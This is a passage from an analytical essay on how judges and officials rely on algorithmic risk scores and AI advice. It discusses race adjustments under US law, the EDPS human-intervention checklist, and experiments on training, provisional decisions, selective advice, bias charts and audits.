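
A judge who lowers Black defendants' scores because a tool has a higher false positive rate for them would make those scores less accurate if the tool's profile resembles the invented one. In that example, flagged people in groups A and B have the same 60% chance of reoffending, so lowering only group A's scores would understate that group's risk.

Sometimes a profile shows that a score overstates the risk for one group. If 60% of white defendants with a certain score reoffend but only 45% of Black defendants do, correcting for race would make the prediction more accurate. A US judge who did this would probably still be acting unlawfully, because she would be treating defendants differently by race. The Constitution allows that only for a compelling reason and by narrowly tailored means. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the US Supreme Court condemned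 expert testimony that a defendant was more likely to be dangerous because he was Black. A judge who corrects a score in a defendant's favour has a better motive, but she is also using race to predict what he will do.

The law on gender is less clear. *Loomis* allowed a tool's formula to use gender but did not settle whether a judge may adjust for it herself. In Canada, sentencing judges must consider the particular circumstances of Indigenous offenders. As part of considering an offender's history, a judge there could probably give less weight to a tool that had not been validated for Indigenous people.

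A judge has several lawful options that do not depend on the defendant's group. She can give a doubtful tool less weight in every case. She can ask the agency for the reoffending rate behind a score and let both lawyers comment on the answer. She can also check the inputs and listen for facts the formula leaves out, which may matter more in heavily policed areas if old arrests there raise people's scores.

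A judge can also decide that a flag alone never justifies detention. In the invented example, judges who had been detaining everyone with a flag would spare 160 people in group A and 80 in group B who would not have reoffended. They might also release 240 people in group A and 120 in group B who would reoffend. The rule treats every defendant alike and helps more harmless people in group A, which has more false positives, but a bias profile cannot show whether that benefit justifies the extra crime.

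The agency is responsible for other remedies. It can drop a factor that predicts badly for one group, change the threshold for everyone or stop using the tool. A judge who suspects a problem should record it where the agency and a higher court can see it. Otherwise each judge will adjust for it privately, and defendants with the same score will be treated differently for reasons nobody can check.

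### How published guidance compares

In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, calls for mandatory training on a system's capabilities and limits, exercises based on known failures, and lessons on ethical decision-making and automation bias. It also asks organisations to state in writing that staff may override the system and to record every override.

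This overlaps with much of the syllabus, but the checklist is weaker on numbers. None of its training items covers whether staff know how often a score is right, whom the developer tested it on, or how its errors differ between groups. The checklist recommends showing a confidence score, which tells the user how certain the model is. That score can mislead unless someone has compared it with real outcomes. If software is "90% confident" that a young asylum seeker is an adult but is right in such cases only 70% of the time, the score will lead an officer to trust the software too much.

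The checklist also includes useful ideas missing from the syllabus. One is to review training whenever the system changes. ICE officers who learned in 2016 that their tool could recommend release would have misunderstood the lack of such recommendations after June 2017, when ICE removed that option. Another is to train senior managers, who decide how many cases a clerk must process and how to treat staff who disagree with the tool. The EDPS also suggests planting errors to see whether staff notice them, and periodically testing how well staff decide without the system.

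The EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves, not for judges, and warns that it is not a formal test of compliance. Training should not be used to justify keeping a bad tool, since the EDPS argues that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be in use at all.

The Home Office's IPIC manuals are closer to ordinary staff training. The manual on in-person reporting shows which button to press but doesn't explain how to review a recommendation, so someone trained only from it wouldn't know when to press the button.

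The Copilot training for UK immigration judges, which encourages them to use machine-written summaries, could include an exercise on omissions. A trainer would give each judge a real interview transcript and a summary with one important fact missing. The judge would list the disputed issues from the summary alone, then check the list against the transcript.

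## Whether training and decision procedures change reliance

Training and decision procedures should help people follow right advice and reject wrong advice, which researchers call appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. A measure that reduces one can easily increase the other. For example, an exercise on omissions in AI summaries might lead an immigration judge to refuse to use any summary, even though most may be sound.

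### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

Suppose an office's tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The results are invented.

| | Officials follow it | Officials reject it |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | 14 | 6 |

If rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to the right decision, the officials decide 78 of the 100 cases correctly. Their manager, worried that they followed 14 wrong recommendations, issues a stern warning, and they then follow about a sixth fewer of both the right and the wrong recommendations. They now follow 12 wrong recommendations instead of 14, but they reject 20 right ones instead of 8, so they decide only 68 cases correctly. An agency that looked only at the agreement rate, which fell from 86% to 72%, might think the warning had worked.

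A rise in agreement with the advice can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed right advice or rejected wrong advice in 61.8% of cases when they saw only an overall recommendation, and in 66.9% when the researchers also broke the advice down by type of data and explained it. The score rose because participants followed more of the advice, which was right 75% of the time, and not because they got better at telling right advice from wrong. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%. An agency therefore needs to know both the share of right recommendations its staff follow (90% in the invented office before the warning) and the share of wrong ones they reject (30%).

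A person can check a summary fairly easily by comparing it with the transcript. An individual risk score is harder to check, because waiting to see whether someone is arrested does not show whether the score was right. If 34% of people with a score of 5 have a new arrest, the score was not wrong about the other 66%. Researchers can instead study scores based on faulty data, as they did at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, or measure accuracy over many decisions.

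### Training in which the tool fails

Some of the best evidence on training comes from an experiment with a simulated spacecraft. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, taught 23 engineering students to run its life-support system with a computer aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half the students, the aid also missed two of ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them how well they had detected faults on their own.

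In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% also missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Like the experiments on the *Loomis* advisement, this one suggests that just telling people about a tool's limits does little to change how much they rely on it.

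When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22% of the warned group overlooked it, almost the same share as in the other group. The warned group seem to have learned from a single real failure what the others had learned in training. Judges seldom learn this way, because nobody can tell a judge that the man she detained would have come back to court. Trainers therefore have to show them failures, for example old files in which someone later discovered that the tool had used a false entry.

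The benefit was also narrow. For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Those who had learned that the alarm could miss a fault did so about as often as the others. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which trainees who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check the system more often when the alarm was silent. A caseworker who has practised finding omissions in summaries may therefore still overlook an invented fact, and each kind of failure probably needs its own exercise.

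Checking does not always help either. Over the first nine faults, students who later spotted the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed it. Yet a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had first looked at every reading they needed to disprove it. A judge could likewise read in the file that prosecutors had dropped a charge and fail to connect this with the score.

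*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with the spacecraft results, though it sounds more pessimistic, because training there made one type of error rarer without eliminating it. A court could accept that partial gain, provided it did not use the training to justify buying a worse tool.

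### General knowledge, self-knowledge and expertise

A general lesson on artificial intelligence would be cheaper than an exercise built around one tool, but it may also be less effective. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) reports that participants followed wrong recommendations even when they could usually do the task unaided, saw that the system had very low confidence in its answer and had the expertise to understand what that meant. They were responding to online scenarios with no real consequences, so they may have been less careful than an official would be. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a ministry can prevent overreliance with a video about how machine learning works.

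People also need to know how good their own judgment is. *Knowing About Knowing* reports that a tutorial made people's assessments of their own performance more accurate. Participants who overrated themselves tended to reject too much good advice, and the tutorial helped them rely on the AI more appropriately. But it could make reliance worse for those who had underrated themselves. If judges respond the same way, giving them all the same course will help some and harm others. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most bail judges did worse than the tool and a few did better, so a trainer would want to show each judge her own results.

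Professionals may rely on AI too little, rather than too much as courts fear. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that, in three versions of its task, professional tutors were more likely than people recruited online to give a wrong answer when the AI's suggestion was right. Training that taught such people only to be suspicious of AI would make their decisions worse.

None of these experiments trained judges, probation officers or immigration officers. They suggest that practice with real failures might help a court more than a lecture would, but this is still an open question.

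### Deciding before seeing the advice

Instead of training judges, a court could require them to enter a provisional decision before the software displays the score. They could then keep the decision or revise it. Researchers call procedures that make people think before they can rely on advice "cognitive forcing".

Green and Chen tried several ways of presenting a risk score to lay people in a bail experiment, and those who made a prediction before seeing the score were the most accurate. Noti and Chen (2023), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, repeated the procedure with new participants, and people who could revise a first answer again did better than people who never saw a score. In both experiments, the people who could revise their answers still did worse than the tool alone.

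Giving a first answer before seeing the tool's estimate only partly protected people from bad advice. Noti and Chen reanalysed the earlier data and found that the person's first answer was closer to the outcome than the tool's estimate in 36% of predictions. In 32% of those cases, seeing the estimate made the person's answer worse. Some of this loss is less serious than it sounds, because the first answer may have been closer by luck. A guess of 10% will be closer than an estimate of 30% whenever the defendant stays out of trouble, even if 30% was the correct rate for people like him.

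People may also think less independently as they get used to a tool. Participants who never saw the tool's estimates predicted a risk of zero in 10.5% of cases, and these predictions were more accurate than usual. The tool never predicted zero, and participants who saw its estimate after every answer learned to almost never predict zero either. A judge who uses a tool daily could end up entering a guess at the score as her provisional decision. A court could test for this by withholding the score in a random share of cases and checking whether her first decisions in those cases still differed from the tool's recommendations.

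Giving a first answer can also make people stubborn. When participants' first answer differed from the tool's estimate, they adopted that exact estimate only 31% of the time. This resistance protects a defendant whose score is too high, but it doesn't help one whose low score should have changed the judge's mind.

### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen trained a second model to predict whether the tool's estimate would be more accurate than the person's first answer. The software displayed the estimate only when the model predicted that it would be, which was in about 37% of cases. Each of the 1,096 online participants estimated 50 defendants' risk of breaking their release terms. The table shows three of the five groups, with any estimate above 30% counted as high risk.

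| | Never saw the estimate | Always saw it after a first answer | Saw it only when the model expected it to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (1 minus the squared error) | 0.719 | 0.770 | 0.781 |
| Adopted the tool's exact estimate when it differed | – | 31% | 74% |
| False positive rate | 53% | 38% | 23% |
| Share of violators rated low risk | 36% | 42% | 51% |

People who saw the tool's estimate only in selected cases were slightly more accurate than people who always saw it, and about as accurate as the tool itself. People who saw it in randomly chosen cases did worse than those who always saw it, so the gain came from how the cases were chosen and not merely from seeing less advice.

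The large fall in false positives came with a rise in false negatives. About 33% of the defendants in the experiment broke their release terms. At that rate, selective advice would produce about 100 fewer false positives and about 30 more false negatives per 1,000 defendants than constant advice. The share of defendants labeled high risk would fall from 45% to 31%. Selective advice therefore made people more lenient as well as more accurate, and a court that adopted it would treat fewer defendants as dangerous. The racial disparity in errors was about the same under both procedures.

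The second model was right about whether to display the estimate only 74% of the time. The published averages imply that about a third of the estimates it displayed went to people whose first answer was already at least as good as the estimate. People gave advice more weight when they received it less often, at least in the group that saw it at random, so wrong advice could do more damage when advice is rare.

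The idea deserves a trial, but courts would face other problems. If the software gave no advice, a judge might assume that its assessment matched hers, and the defence would not know whether a score existed. To train the second model, a court would need thousands of its own judges' first answers and the outcomes of those cases, but nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Noti and Chen avoided this problem by using only defendants whom courts had released. They also caution that their findings from online workers may not apply to judges.

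### A chart of the tool's bias beside its recommendation

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people decide more fairly if they see how biased a tool is while deciding. In the study, 48 lay people in the United States granted or denied parole in cases adapted from the COMPAS data. Each person decided some cases unaided, some with a recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed the size and direction of the tool's ethnic bias and how much each factor contributed to it. The researchers simulated the tool's recommendations so that exactly half were right, and generated the charts from random numbers.

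Accuracy was about 60% throughout. Participants agreed with the recommendation 59% of the time without the chart and 57% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. They found the version with the chart harder to use. Only 65% correctly identified how biased the tool was, and only 60% identified which group the bias harmed.

Daish and colleagues nevertheless report that the chart made decisions much fairer, because each participant's accuracy differed less between Black and white parole candidates. This result is doubtful because each participant decided 8 cases unaided, 16 with a recommendation and 32 with the chart, and chance produces bigger gaps in smaller samples. The last row of the table below is a separate calculation of the average gap for people who treat both groups identically and are right 60% of the time.

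| | Unaided | Recommendation | Recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Reported racial gap in accuracy | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

The reported gaps shrink about as much as they would if nobody had been biased at any stage. Daish and colleagues write that a simulation they ran beforehand showed no significant effect from the unequal numbers of cases in each condition, but the calculation suggests otherwise. The experiment would need repeating with equal numbers.

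The share of parole denials that were correct also rose, from 45% unaided to 63% with the chart. But half the candidates in the unaided cases had reoffended, so a group that was right 60% of the time overall must have been right in more than half of its denials. The 45% average therefore suggests that people who denied parole only once or twice, or never, pulled the figure down. Fewer people would be in that position with 32 cases each.

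Even if the result were convincing, a US judge who saw the chart would have no clearly lawful way to adjust a defendant's score based on race.

### Accountability, reasons and audits

People may check a tool more carefully if they expect to justify what they did. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on automated cockpits in which social accountability reduced automation bias, and they consider this important for judges, who are often elected and in the public eye. But the effect depends on what people are accountable for. The bail judges who followed more recommendations to detain just before an election were accountable to voters, who notice when a released defendant commits a crime but rarely hear about a harmless person in jail. ICE officers answered to supervisors who might overrule a release. A court that wants accurate decisions has to hold people accountable for how well they examined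 the case, regardless of what they decided.

Decision procedures could require a reason for every decision, so that agreeing with the tool is no less work than overriding it. Requiring a reason for agreement could also expose deference. A judge could not simply cite a high score, but would have to name a fact in the file that supports the recommendation and say whether the tool had already counted it. A judge who had to write that a missed hearing justified detention might notice that the score already included it.

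A judge required to give reasons can use stock phrases, or follow the score and cite some other respectable fact. Recording a provisional decision before she sees the score would help, because the file would then show if she had intended to release the defendant until she saw it. She should give a reason whether or not she changes her mind, since a rule that applied only to changes would discourage her from making them. This design is plausible, but the experiments described above did not test it.

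Audits are plausible for similar reasons, provided that they cover agreement as well as overrides. In the invented office, before the warning, officials overrode 14 recommendations, and 8 of those overrides were mistakes. An auditor who reviewed only overrides would conclude that staff should follow the tool more, and would miss the larger problem, the 14 wrong recommendations that staff had followed. Because agreement is far more common, the auditor could review every override and, say, one in five accepted recommendations, then weight the results accordingly.

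The auditor should form her own view of each file before seeing what the tool recommended, or she may defer to it too. With risk scores, she can check whether the inputs were correct and whether the reasons match the file. She should not mark a release as a mistake merely because the person was arrested again.

Auditors can learn much more when they know which recommendations were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of sentencing recommendations in Maryland that contained human errors. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. An average override rate would have hidden that difference. A court that discovers a fault in its data could make the same comparison without planting errors in real cases.

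### The time each measure takes

| Measure | Who has tested it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with real failures | Students in a simulated spacecraft | An hour with the aid, after a four-hour session on finding faults by hand |
| A decision before the advice | Lay people in bail cases | One more entry in every case |
| Advice only when likely to help | Lay people in bail cases | The same entry, with less advice to read, plus the work of building and checking a second model |
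| A bias chart | Lay people in parole cases, with simulated advice | A short introductory video, then a chart to read in every case |
| Accountability | Participants in cockpit studies | Depends on what people must justify |
| Reasons for agreement and overrides | Plausible but untested here | A sentence or two in every case |
| Audits of both | Plausible but untested here | None at the hearing, but a reviewer has to read the files |

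Short steps added to each case add up over a day. If a provisional decision takes 20 seconds and a written reason takes a minute, a judge with 40 bail cases a day will need another 53 minutes. A clerk who has 90 seconds per case and must spend a minute writing a reason will have 30 seconds left to read the file. An audit adds no time to hearings, and reviewing 200 files a year at 20 minutes each would take one reviewer about 67 hours.

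Time pressure may cause over-reliance, according to research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* likewise links poor monitoring of automated systems to other tasks competing for a person's attention. An agency that adds forms without reducing caseloads could therefore make its staff rely on the tool more.
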